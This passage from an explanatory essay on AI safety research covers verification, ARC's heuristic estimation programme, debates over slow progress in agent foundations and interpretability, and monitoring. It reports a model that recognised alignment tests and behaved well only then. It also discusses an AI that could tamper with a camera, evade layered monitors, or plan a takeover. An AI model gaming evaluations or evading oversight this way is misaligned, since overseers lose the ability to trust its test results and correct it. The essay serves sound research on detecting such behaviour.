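Most of these proofs are also local. A proof about one photograph covers only tiny changes to that photograph, so the next photograph needs a new proof. Some proofs in the competition cover every state a system can be in, within set limits, but only for controllers with 1,000 to 4,000 weights and at most six inputs. The proofs by Gross and colleagues cover every possible list, but only for a model with about 8,300 weights. VGG-16 is far larger, but its 18 proofs are all local. The Gemma model that Google DeepMind used to test detectors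 of harmful intent is about 65 times larger than VGG-16. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on methods for large GPT-style models.

### How hard it is to find the circuit

Gross and colleagues found their explanation by hand. For a large network, researchers would need a program to find the circuit, which is itself a difficult problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied many versions of this problem for networks made of ordinary layers of neurons, which transformers also contain.

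In one version, the goal is to find a circuit, a small group of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when it runs alone. For a single input, a researcher can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it. Finding one is hard, because *n* neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups, and deciding whether a circuit below a given size exists is NP-complete. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means searching all the inputs for a disagreement, which is the verification problem again.

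Adolfi and colleagues show that many simpler versions of the problem are still hard, including ones where the network has few layers or an approximate answer would do.

They also found useful versions that are easy to solve. In one, the goal is to find a circuit that reproduces the output on one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Suppose a researcher removes neurons one by one in any order. The full network gives the right output and an empty one presumably doesn't, so at some step the output must go from right to wrong. Binary search finds such a step in about 20 runs, even with a million neurons. The circuit just before that step meets the definition, though it may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

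These hardness results concern the worst case. If no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, then no program can verify every network both quickly and correctly. But the hardness proofs rely on networks built to encode a difficult puzzle, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like them. The faster proofs for collision-avoidance networks show that the networks people use can be much easier to verify than the worst case.

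Adolfi and colleagues' results also don't rule out fast methods that sometimes give poor answers. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that needs compute roughly proportional to the square of the number of places it examines in the network. This is consistent with their results because the method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit or one that matches the model on every input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues the more demanding goal of finding circuits automatically and proving guarantees about them.

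To use such a method for a safety guarantee, a researcher would have to know what makes trained networks easier to verify than the worst case and confirm that the network in question has that property. Checking the network's outputs isn't enough, because a network can be rewritten to be harder to verify without changing its outputs. A tool called ReluSplitter, which supplied some of the competition's problems, does this. More generally, cryptographic theory suggests that weights could be deliberately obfuscated so that no efficient inspection would work.

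## Estimates in place of proofs

A proof has to allow for the worst combination of unexplained errors, even when most of them would normally cancel out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is instead trying to calculate what usually happens. Its researchers want to use a network's weights to estimate how often the network will misbehave, even if nobody can prove the estimate. This is the most developed attempt to explain a whole network without requiring proof.

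### Presuming independence

Mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs. Near a billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one *n* in 429. This chance falls so slowly as the numbers grow that the expected number of pairs would be infinite.

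The two events aren't quite independent. If *n* is a prime above 2, it is odd, so *n* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring the estimate to about one in 325. This is a heuristic argument, meaning that it treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, its conclusion can change when people learn new facts.

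ARC's programme depends on the no-coincidence principle, a conjecture that when a heuristic estimate is badly wrong there is a structural reason, and that anyone who knows the reason can correct the estimate. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) argues that mathematicians and physicists already work this way, since they have eventually understood nearly every surprising result of this kind. Neural networks are the exception. Tests show that GPT-5.6 solves most randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict its success rate from its weights. Christiano thinks that networks differ from other computations only in being more complicated.

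### Tested numbers and untested ones

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) illustrates this by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If someone factorises 1,000 of these numbers chosen at random and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors, the sampling estimate is 52%.

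A mechanistic estimate could start from the presumptions that half of all numbers have an even number of prime factors and that the result for one number gives no information about any other. The 1,000 results then count only for those 1,000 numbers, and the estimate moves from 50% to 50.000002%. The mechanistic estimate is much better here, because mathematicians have proved that the share approaches half. No one has yet proved the second presumption.

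In other cases, a mechanistic estimate can be far worse than sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) imagines a network that outputs 1 on all hundred inputs someone tries, while a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate stays close to 0 because a hundred inputs are a tiny share of the total. If the network always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is completely wrong until someone supplies the reason the network does so.

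ARC accepts this weakness because sampling fails in the case ARC worries about most, a system that behaves well whenever anyone tests it. Winer extends the rule to parts of a network, so seeing a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs is no reason to expect it on other inputs. He admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and that readers of his essay won't fully grasp the concept.

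### The matching sampling principle

Estimating a network's average output from 1/*ε*² random inputs gives an expected squared error of *ε*² times the output's variance. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for random networks of any architecture, some mechanistic estimator is at least this accurate on average with about the same computation. The estimator needs only the weights, because a random network has no learned structure to explain.

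For a trained network, the estimator also receives an explanation of the structure that training produced. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and it doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC's first version of this conjecture had a loophole because the explanation could contain the answer. The current version requires one explanation to work, on average, for many randomly chosen questions about the network. In the version closest to practical use, a second algorithm tracks training and builds the explanation, using about as much compute as the training itself.

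Researchers hope that a method that matches sampling everywhere will do much better on highly structured networks. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the explanation establishes that they are independent, the estimator multiplies the chances and gets 10⁻¹⁸. A few million samples are enough to estimate the three chances separately, while sampling the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸. The estimate depends heavily on the claim of independence, because a system trying to cause the catastrophe would bring about all three conditions together. Winer therefore describes the goal as breaking a model into pieces that can't conspire.

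Even if the conjecture is true, it provides a weaker guarantee than the proofs by Gross and colleagues. Their bounds hold for a specific network, and anyone who doubts them can rerun the calculation. ARC promises accuracy only on average, over random networks or over the randomness in training, and does not require that the explanation be verifiable.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best results so far concern multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of ordinary layers of neurons. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give such a network random weights and estimate its average output over Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs. They do this with cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure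 how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, *K*, and start from the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. At each multiplication by a table of weights *W*, update the cumulants exactly. For example, a covariance table *C* becomes *WCW*ᵀ, where *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped.
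3. At each activation function, such as ReLU, approximate the function by a polynomial fitted to each neuron's mean and variance, and use it to calculate the new cumulants.
4. Repeat for every layer, and return the means at the output.

Suppose, for example, that two neurons receive independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each activation has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A neuron in the next layer receives the first activation minus the second, which has mean 0 and variance 0.68. An estimator with *K* = 2 treats this difference as Gaussian and calculates that the neuron's average output after ReLU is 0.33. The correct average is 0.28, and the estimate is too high because the difference isn't Gaussian.

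In a wide layer, each neuron adds up many such terms, and a sum of many nearly independent terms is close to Gaussian. With 128 independent pairs like this one, the error falls from 17% to about 0.04%. In general, Wu and colleagues find that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*, where *n* is the number of neurons in each layer. To get this rate, they had to add corrections for each neuron's variance, which does not shrink as the layer widens. When they left these corrections out, the error stopped falling with width.

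Under the paper's theorem, the method can reach a given accuracy with about *n* times less computation than sampling. The theorem applies to networks of fixed depth and sufficient width, at high enough accuracy, and with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The experiments used ReLU, with 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers and *K* = 4, they did worse than sampling. These comparisons use operation counts rather than running time, most of which is taken up by some minor operations in the current code.

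Wu and colleagues also estimated the chance that a network's output exceeds a threshold, as a simple stand-in for a rare catastrophe. When that chance is below about 1 in 5,700, an estimate from 5,695 samples is less accurate than a guess of zero. With a similar amount of computation, their method had a relative error below 30% for chances of about 1 in 570,000. If the method worked on trained networks, developers could reduce the probability of an event that had never occurred in training or testing.

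### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve these methods, which it acknowledged "break down as the depth grows". The contest allowed any approach, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep.

At that depth, the published entries have not yet confirmed ARC's expectation. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that runs every network on the same carefully spaced inputs, whatever its weights, and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), another team improved cumulant propagation enough to cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of this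 kind of structured sampling. The same team's stronger entry combined the two approaches, using cumulants from the first nine layers to correct the sampling result. This correction lowered the error by about 18%.

The census is one contestant's survey, written with help from a language model. When it appeared in August, the organisers had not announced results on unseen networks, and a final rescoring had removed two leading entries that no published technique could explain. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep and is open for submissions until 17 October 2026. These networks should suit cumulant propagation better, because Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error depends on depth divided by width, which has dropped from 1/8 to 1/64. An early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*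 (2026), gives three quarters of the weight to covariance propagation and one quarter to sampling, and reports an error about 25% below its baseline.

### What training adds

All these networks are untrained and have random weights. Cumulant propagation works on them because low-order cumulants hold most of the information, so the method can drop the high-order ones. Training can make the high-order cumulants the largest, and dropping them then discards the most important information. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer were trained.

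ARC hopes to follow each piece of structure as training adds it. Observing the whole process might also get around obfuscated weights, which no efficient method could interpret from the finished network alone. Winer uses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, as an example. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine the finished network, so in one sense a short program explains it, but running that program takes as long as the original training. He suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

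Winer calls his ideas about learned structure half-baked and writes that ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He adds that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano writes in the comments on his essay that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He would count it as a huge milestone to succeed on AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, one of which has only 432 weights.

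### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. He explained his reasons in a series of posts that ARC recommended on its blog, and Christiano replied to them in 2026.

Matolcsi's main objection was that some facts about a network cannot be explained by its internals alone. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear in that order in its training text. If an explanation is allowed to assume this, it might also be allowed to assume that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, and that assumption could conceal deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

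Christiano replied that ARC now takes nothing about the network's own computation as given. It had once considered treating some such facts as unexplainable, like a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. Now it wants to predict how much losing the queen lowers a particular chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing the same number of games. Only facts about the data can be starting points, and the method should prefer simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". A claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for something simpler that implies it.

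The second objection concerns how to divide the effort of explaining a model. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might use up its effort rediscovering Newton's theory and never explain the deception. Matolcsi thought ARC had to solve this problem to explain anything interesting, and that ARC had no idea how.

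Christiano thinks ARC no longer needs to decide what to explain. It now plans to build one explanation of everything the network has learned, which might contain a trillion numbers for a network with a trillion weights. The explanation leaves out details with no structure behind them, and the estimator works those out when someone asks about them. This plan is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but Christiano acknowledges that it makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious. ARC would have to explain all learned structure, which it cannot yet do for AlgZoo.

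Matolcsi also asked how an explanation drawn from a network's weights could account for things outside the network. If a model succeeds by running code, searching the internet or asking people for help, the reasons for its success include how the code, the internet and those people behave. A researcher still at ARC agreed in 2025 that no realistic use of the method could avoid this problem. Christiano's answer is to learn facts about the environment from data, as ordinary machine learning does, and then explain the network mechanistically, taking those facts as given. Winer argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped the outside world to fool a model's developers, as training may have shaped the model to do.

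The approach can be very efficient when its assumptions are right. Suppose an input follows a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean that is really 0, and the question is how often it exceeds 3. The true answer is 0.135%, so one or two of 1,000 samples will typically exceed 3, and counting them gives a typical error of about 86% of the true value. Estimating the mean from the same samples and calculating the answer from it reduces the typical error to about 10%. But if the real distribution has more extreme values than a Gaussian, the calculation will be wrong however many samples are used. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data. Christiano expects that if the programme fails, it will probably also fail on self-contained problems with no outside data.

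### Good results for the wrong reason

Estimating how often a model causes a catastrophe requires a way to recognise one. ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. The AI can keep the diamond safe, or it can let the diamond go and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks the same. Matolcsi pointed out that an explanation such as "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" fits both cases equally well.

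Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's proposed remedy. It would learn why the camera normally shows a diamond, then raise an alarm if a new picture shows one for a different reason. Winer thinks a working version would cure both deception and reward gaming. But he also writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and that work on it is mostly on hold. Christiano has some ideas about how to refer to the cause of a pattern in observations, but calls them far from complete. In 2025 a researcher at ARC listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most.

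For now, Christiano suggests estimating something simpler, the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. If the explanation captures how a model plans a takeover, this estimate should rise sharply when the model begins one, even though the word "takeover" appears nowhere in the system. Unlike formal verification, this approach doesn't require anyone to define deception in terms of the network's activations. However, the estimate would miss a takeover that even a thorough investigation couldn't uncover.

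### Christiano's odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and described its programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand what they discovered by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent can find explanations for what it has produced. He considers the second bet much riskier and puts its chances at "less than 50-50".

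Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. Matolcsi recalled that his colleagues at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance, so the successes with random networks don't seem to have made Christiano more optimistic than those colleagues were. Christiano still thinks the work is worthwhile, and estimates that it could lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

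These figures are one researcher's judgement about his own programme. The programme does have a clear test, though, which is whether an estimator for trained networks can match sampling using the same amount of compute. If the programme is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

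## The reasons researchers give for the slow progress

Researchers disagree about why agent foundations and sparse autoencoders failed, and they will probably disagree about ARC's programme too if Christiano gives up on it next year. Some think there is no simple theory of intelligence to find. Others blame poor feedback, a shortage of time or people, or the way the field chose its projects, and a few think a guarantee was too much to ask for. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but their predictions differ somewhat, so researchers can check them against what the two programmes found.

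### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and now does research in agent foundations, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for an assumption he saw behind MIRI's work. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate that followed, quotes him describing a mindset in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, but nobody can write a formula like that for an animal's evolutionary fitness, which depends on its whole body and its surroundings. Ngo was sceptical of agent foundations because he expected intelligence to be more like fitness, given how messy it looks in people, animals and neural networks.

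One participant in the debate argued that messiness would matter for safety because people build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be so reliable that whoever works on the next one can ignore it. A programmer who writes *x* + *y* doesn't think about the circuits that do the adding. If a theory of rationality made only rough predictions, nobody could build a long safety argument on it. Demski replied that security experts instead get their confidence from arguments with few assumptions, each of them very likely. His opponent answered that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. That answer has held up well so far. The theorems about logical inductors and infra-Bayesian agents rest on few assumptions, but nobody has shown that a large trained network meets them.

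A reader of Ngo's essay defended the search for simple laws by citing early astronomers. They wrongly assumed that planets move in circles, but the people who eventually found the right law were also looking for a simple one. Ngo replied that physics was an unusually favourable example, and that people who study what makes a start-up succeed get further by experimenting than by writing elegant equations (the exchange is quoted under *Agent foundations*).

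He later commented on the same essay that his position had changed "dramatically", and that he now held something very close to the view he had criticised. In 2026 he argued that people have trouble telling a messy subject from one they don't yet understand, because the best theories are far simpler than almost anyone expected. He wrote that physics must have looked too complicated for *F* = *ma* before Newton, and life too complicated for the theory of evolution before Darwin. He accepts that some subjects have stayed messy.

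In 2018 Ngo took his example of messiness from evolution, and in 2026 he used evolution as one of his examples of a simple theory. Both uses can be right, because natural selection explains why animals are well adapted but doesn't give the fitness of a particular animal. A theory of intelligence might likewise explain why capable agents tend to protect themselves without predicting whether a particular network will, and a developer who wants a guarantee needs that prediction. Ngo's argument is therefore a good reason to keep looking for a theory, but a weaker reason to expect that theory to provide guarantees.

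If there is no simple theory, researchers should get neat results about ideal agents and tiny networks but much less satisfying ones about real systems. Both programmes have followed this pattern. Researchers have explained almost completely how a small network does modular addition. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes larger networks as having some readable structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and says it has seen little progress on that tail. But researchers in a young science would see much the same pattern before they found the right concepts.

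### Experiments in agent foundations

Altair wrote in 2025 that he finds it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to his research. He spends his time reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, he expects them to be dangerous by default, and he thinks existing models don't show the behaviour he is interested in. He thinks researchers already have the information they need and only need to understand it. He points out that cosmologists built a precise theory of the early universe without being able to intervene in it, and that nuclear physicists mostly got reactions and detonations right on the first attempt. But both groups had a lot of data to check their theories against.

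In the longest comment on *Agent foundations*, the commenter objects that researchers can already study two kinds of partial agent, people and current AI models, and that the models are cheap to experiment on. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous system, which may be just as messy. The commenter adds that theorists can't settle by thinking alone how far the models that matter behave like agents. People act like agents with consistent goals only in some parts of their lives.

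Altair replied that by "experiments" he meant things like training networks, not every kind of contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he plans to apply his theory once it yields strong claims. After a little over three years it hasn't yielded any, and he wouldn't be surprised if that took a few more years.

Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists have great difficulty testing, and asked to see any predictions about current or near-future systems. Cole Wyeth replied that he had predicted language models would do reasonably well, without further training, at predicting data from the "universal distribution", an ideal way of weighting programs much like AIXI's, and apparently they do. Wyeth called the connection "very loose" and said he was working on a better example.

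Agent foundations has one excellent source of feedback, because a proof is either valid or not. MIRI's researchers discovered the procrastination paradox by working out what their own designs implied, and they discarded designs that had looked fine at first. But a valid proof doesn't show that its definitions fit anything real, and in more than a decade the field has produced many theorems and very few tests of whether their definitions do. So poor feedback is a good explanation of why agent foundations has stayed so far from real systems.

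It is less clear how much experiments would have helped. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, thinks this depends on what a theory of agents will look like, which he considers an open question. If it resembles the theory of computation, researchers may be able to develop it on a whiteboard. It might instead resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe and simulate the rest.

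### What interpretability researchers measured

Interpretability researchers had plenty of measurements, but some were poor indicators of progress. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress mainly by reconstruction error. By its own account, the team learned little in the first six months about whether the method could do what it had hoped.

The team now recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that stands in for the real goal. A researcher first picks the goal, such as catching a model that hides its aims, then looks for a task where success would be evidence of progress toward that goal, and tries the simplest methods first. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if they see no sign of progress.

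Its main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran the usual alignment tests on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that tracked this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler technique. Google DeepMind's team says the subtraction itself could have caused some of the bad behaviour, but doubts it did.

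Ngo objects that nobody could have justified the most important discoveries in this way. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said what their theories would be good for, especially before they developed them. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They still think interpretability researchers are drawn to it more than its results justify.

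Better measurements would probably have saved interpretability researchers a lot of time, but probably would not have led to a guarantee. Low scores on causal scrubbing, a demanding measure, helped persuade Redwood's team to stop. Developers of formal verifiers have an exact measure and a yearly competition, and they have made great progress, but on properties that are easy to state. A method can also do well on a proxy task, as on any ordinary test, and still fail at the real one. Google DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly say they should lie, and then miss real deception.

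The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* applies the point about feedback to ARC. It expresses scepticism about ARC's heuristic arguments because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trying things, often with crude tricks, and not from sophisticated theory. It predicts that researchers will make these systems safe in the same way. ARC's contest partly answers this objection, since it scores every estimate against the true value. But the contest uses random networks, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a method would do what ARC wants on trained ones.

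### Working under a deadline

MIRI gave up its main hopes for the project it had begun in 2017 partly because the work was moving slowly. It described the field as working under a deadline, and argued that if a project is too slow to affect the first very capable systems, its researchers should switch to one that still could. This can apply even to a project that is going well. If a theory needs thirty more years and dangerous AI arrives in ten, only the parts that are useful before the theory is finished will help.

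If lack of time were the main problem, the work should have moved steadily closer to its goal, and agent foundations only partly did. Soares counted serious progress on two or three of his five problems by 2016, and later researchers repaired several faults in the early designs. Yet twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, Demski and colleagues still presented their tiling results as sketches, which were hardly easier to apply to a trained network than the first such results.

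The models that interpretability researchers are trying to understand keep getting larger. Tools can now verify the small collision-avoidance networks that once took days to check, but companies have meanwhile built language models thousands of times larger than any network in the verification competition's main results. More years of research would help only if the methods improved faster than the models grew.

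Defenders of foundational research reply that nobody knows how much time is left, and that a short deadline would hurt every approach. They also think cruder methods might work on the first very capable systems but fail on later ones, when a theory could still be useful. Demski told his critics that he too was pessimistic about finishing a theory in time. He was even more pessimistic about safety without one, so he worked on the assumption that there would be enough time. That is a reasonable bet given his view of the alternatives, but other researchers are much more optimistic about them.

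### How much effort went in

The field has been small. A comment on *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* contrasts 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 people working to make AI more capable, and argues that this is a reason for hope because humanity hasn't yet tried to solve the problem. These rough figures are a few years old and cover far more than agent foundations and interpretability.

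MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, some of it on moving staff during the pandemic. The 2017 project was its largest research focus, so agent foundations got only part of that money.

*How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) estimates how much effort the whole problem needs by comparing it with earlier projects in years of work. It concludes that AI safety is harder than developing the steam engine, but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its guess is that researchers have done 10% to 20% of the work, though nobody can know the total while the method is still missing. It argues that they are unlikely to finish in time at the current rate, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth.

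In 2020, MIRI's problem was the lack of a research direction that its leaders believed in, not a lack of money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the work on AI safety, gave it $4.38 million that year, well over half of MIRI's spending. MIRI decided not to hold its winter fundraiser because it was changing its plans. More researchers might have found a direction, but only if they had brought ideas of their own.

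Interpretability is a better test of this explanation, because far more people joined the field. Many of them worked on sparse autoencoders and quickly found the method's faults. More work on that method would probably not have produced a guarantee, but more work on other methods might have.

A shortage of researchers remains a plausible explanation for the slow progress of agent foundations, because only a small group has ever worked on it. Altair would like the field to have as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology had, but it has never had that many.

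### Secrecy, funding and easy problems

MIRI may have made its own work harder by keeping most of it private. Its policy was to keep research private by default, and it warned in 2020 that its published work was unrepresentative. The main argument for such secrecy is that a better understanding of intelligence might also help people build dangerous systems sooner. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes or taking over an idea when its inventors give up on it. This explanation applies most to the 2017 project. It explains much less of the slow progress in agent foundations, where MIRI published logical induction, Cartesian frames and many other results, and almost none of it in interpretability, where researchers have published a great deal.

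Ngo puts much of the blame on Open Philanthropy. Its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000, which he regards largely as payment for the time MIRI had spent being evaluated. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, groups at universities almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million. Ngo thinks the foundation was following prestige. He cites Daniel Dewey, who argued in 2017 against giving MIRI much more, partly because agent foundations had little support among AI researchers and so wouldn't attract many of them to the field. Ngo points out that most of those researchers didn't yet take the danger seriously.

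The funders may also have been right about the research. Ngo acknowledges that he could seem to be promoting his own field. One person who replied to him, a contributor to the early work on programs that cooperate by proof, sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems companies are now developing. This person loves the subject as mathematics and philosophy and dislikes seeing people oversell it.

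According to a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, so when it seemed to admit defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. This may well have kept newcomers away after 2020, but it can't explain why MIRI lost hope.

John Wentworth's 2024 essay makes a broader complaint about how researchers choose problems. Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on AI policy. Bob picks an easier problem and gets results, so he stays and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

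Wentworth adds that people flinch from problems when they can't see where to start, then find reasons to work on something easier. He also thinks the student groups that supply many recruits don't bring in enough people with the necessary skills, which he puts at roughly the level of a physics PhD. Similarly, a company racing to build advanced AI will prefer whichever theory of safety is most compatible with racing. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo argues that "pragmatic" safety research helped the leading companies advance AI so much that it is now hard to distinguish from capabilities research.

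In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth assumes that most researchers avoid the hard problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. According to a later review of the piece, he is wrong about the technical background of people in one large training programme, and much of what he describes is researchers' sensible preference for problems they can solve.

The history of interpretability partly supports Wentworth's view that researchers drift towards easy problems. Reconstruction scores kept improving while Google DeepMind's team learned little, much like Bob's results in the story. But that team and Redwood's both published evidence against their own methods and then moved on, although they could have kept producing papers. Wentworth could answer that they left for easier problems, but his account would then be hard to test, because it would fit whether researchers stayed or left.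 It also can't explain the slow progress in agent foundations, where researchers deliberately chose hard problems and worked on them for years.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, blames the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability on deference. He complains of a "genius worship culture" in the AI safety community and names Chris Olah, one of the pioneers of the approach, as an example. Hendrycks has criticised the approach for years, left it out of a list of open problems in AI safety, and considers its disappointing results entirely foreseeable. Google DeepMind's later view that the field over-invested in sparse autoencoders agrees with part of his criticism, but it isn't evidence that deference was the cause. Researchers also had good scientific reasons to be excited when sparse autoencoders first found readable features in leading commercial models.

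### Whether a guarantee was too much to ask for

Google DeepMind's team now thinks interpretability can help make advanced AI safe without a nearly complete description of a network. A researcher who answered Ngo's criticism took a similar view of the whole field. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" the problem, but he thinks many partial measures could greatly reduce the risk. He believes most progress in the world happens this way.

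If the demand for guarantees was the main obstacle, researchers who dropped it should have started to get useful results, and in interpretability they have. Smith and colleagues detected harmful requests almost perfectly in tests of a simple probe, and Lindsey's team exposed a serious flaw in Anthropic's tests, both without needing a full account of the model.

This explanation fits agent foundations less well, because MIRI's staff wanted a clear specification of what to aim for rather than a safety proof. They haven't produced even that specification, so dropping the demand for proof would not have been enough.

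The difficulty of getting a guarantee also does not show that developers can do without one. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case is evidence for both sides. Lindsey's team found the problem without fully understanding the model, as critics of guarantees would expect. But the model had passed the tests because it recognised them, much like the situation that made Soares and Fallenstein distrust testing in 2014. The team caught this case by looking for awareness of tests, but nobody knows how many other problems the same methods would miss, or whether they would work as well on a more capable model.

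### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Three of the explanations are especially hard to tell apart: intelligence has no simple theory, researchers have had too little time, or too few of them have tried. Any of these would explain why the work so far is elegant but partial and doesn't apply to the systems companies sell. Ngo, Demski and their critics can therefore study the same theorems without changing their opinions.

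ARC's work on AlgZoo may provide better evidence. Its networks are so small that a small team should be able to study one thoroughly, so researchers can't easily blame size if they fail. If ARC explains these networks but fails on larger ones, cost and lack of time will look like the main obstacles. If several good teams can't explain even the small ones, that will be evidence that the networks are messy inside, although ARC's standard for an explanation might also be too strict.

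MIRI's 2017 project might have been similar evidence about building AI without gradient descent if MIRI had published more of it.

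## Which ambitions researchers now consider realistic

Most researchers have had to choose what to work on without waiting for AlgZoo to settle why progress has been slow. Their choices depend largely on how much assurance they think anyone can get. Some want only to understand a model well enough to catch particular problems. Others still hope to understand a whole network or to prove things about its effects on the world. MIRI's leaders want more assurance than anyone can now offer, and have turned to persuading governments to stop AI development until that assurance is available.

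### Partial understanding for particular tasks

When Neel Nanda entered interpretability research, he thought researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said he could no longer see a realistic way to understand enough for "robust guarantees". He compared guaranteeing that a network isn't deceptive to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you, and he doubted that any other method could provide such a guarantee either. He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal, but now saw "a high chance this is a medium big deal".

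Nanda wants to use interpretability to improve tests, monitor models in use and investigate incidents. Monitoring adds to the cost of running a model, so it has to be cheap. Linear probes are cheap enough to run on every request, but their near-perfect scores at detecting harmful prompts are less impressive than they look because few people have been able to try to fool them yet.

Wiblin summarises Nanda's position as the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which each layer of protection has holes but the layers together stop most accidents. This approach works only if the layers miss different actions, and an AI trying to avoid detection would look for actions that get past all of them.

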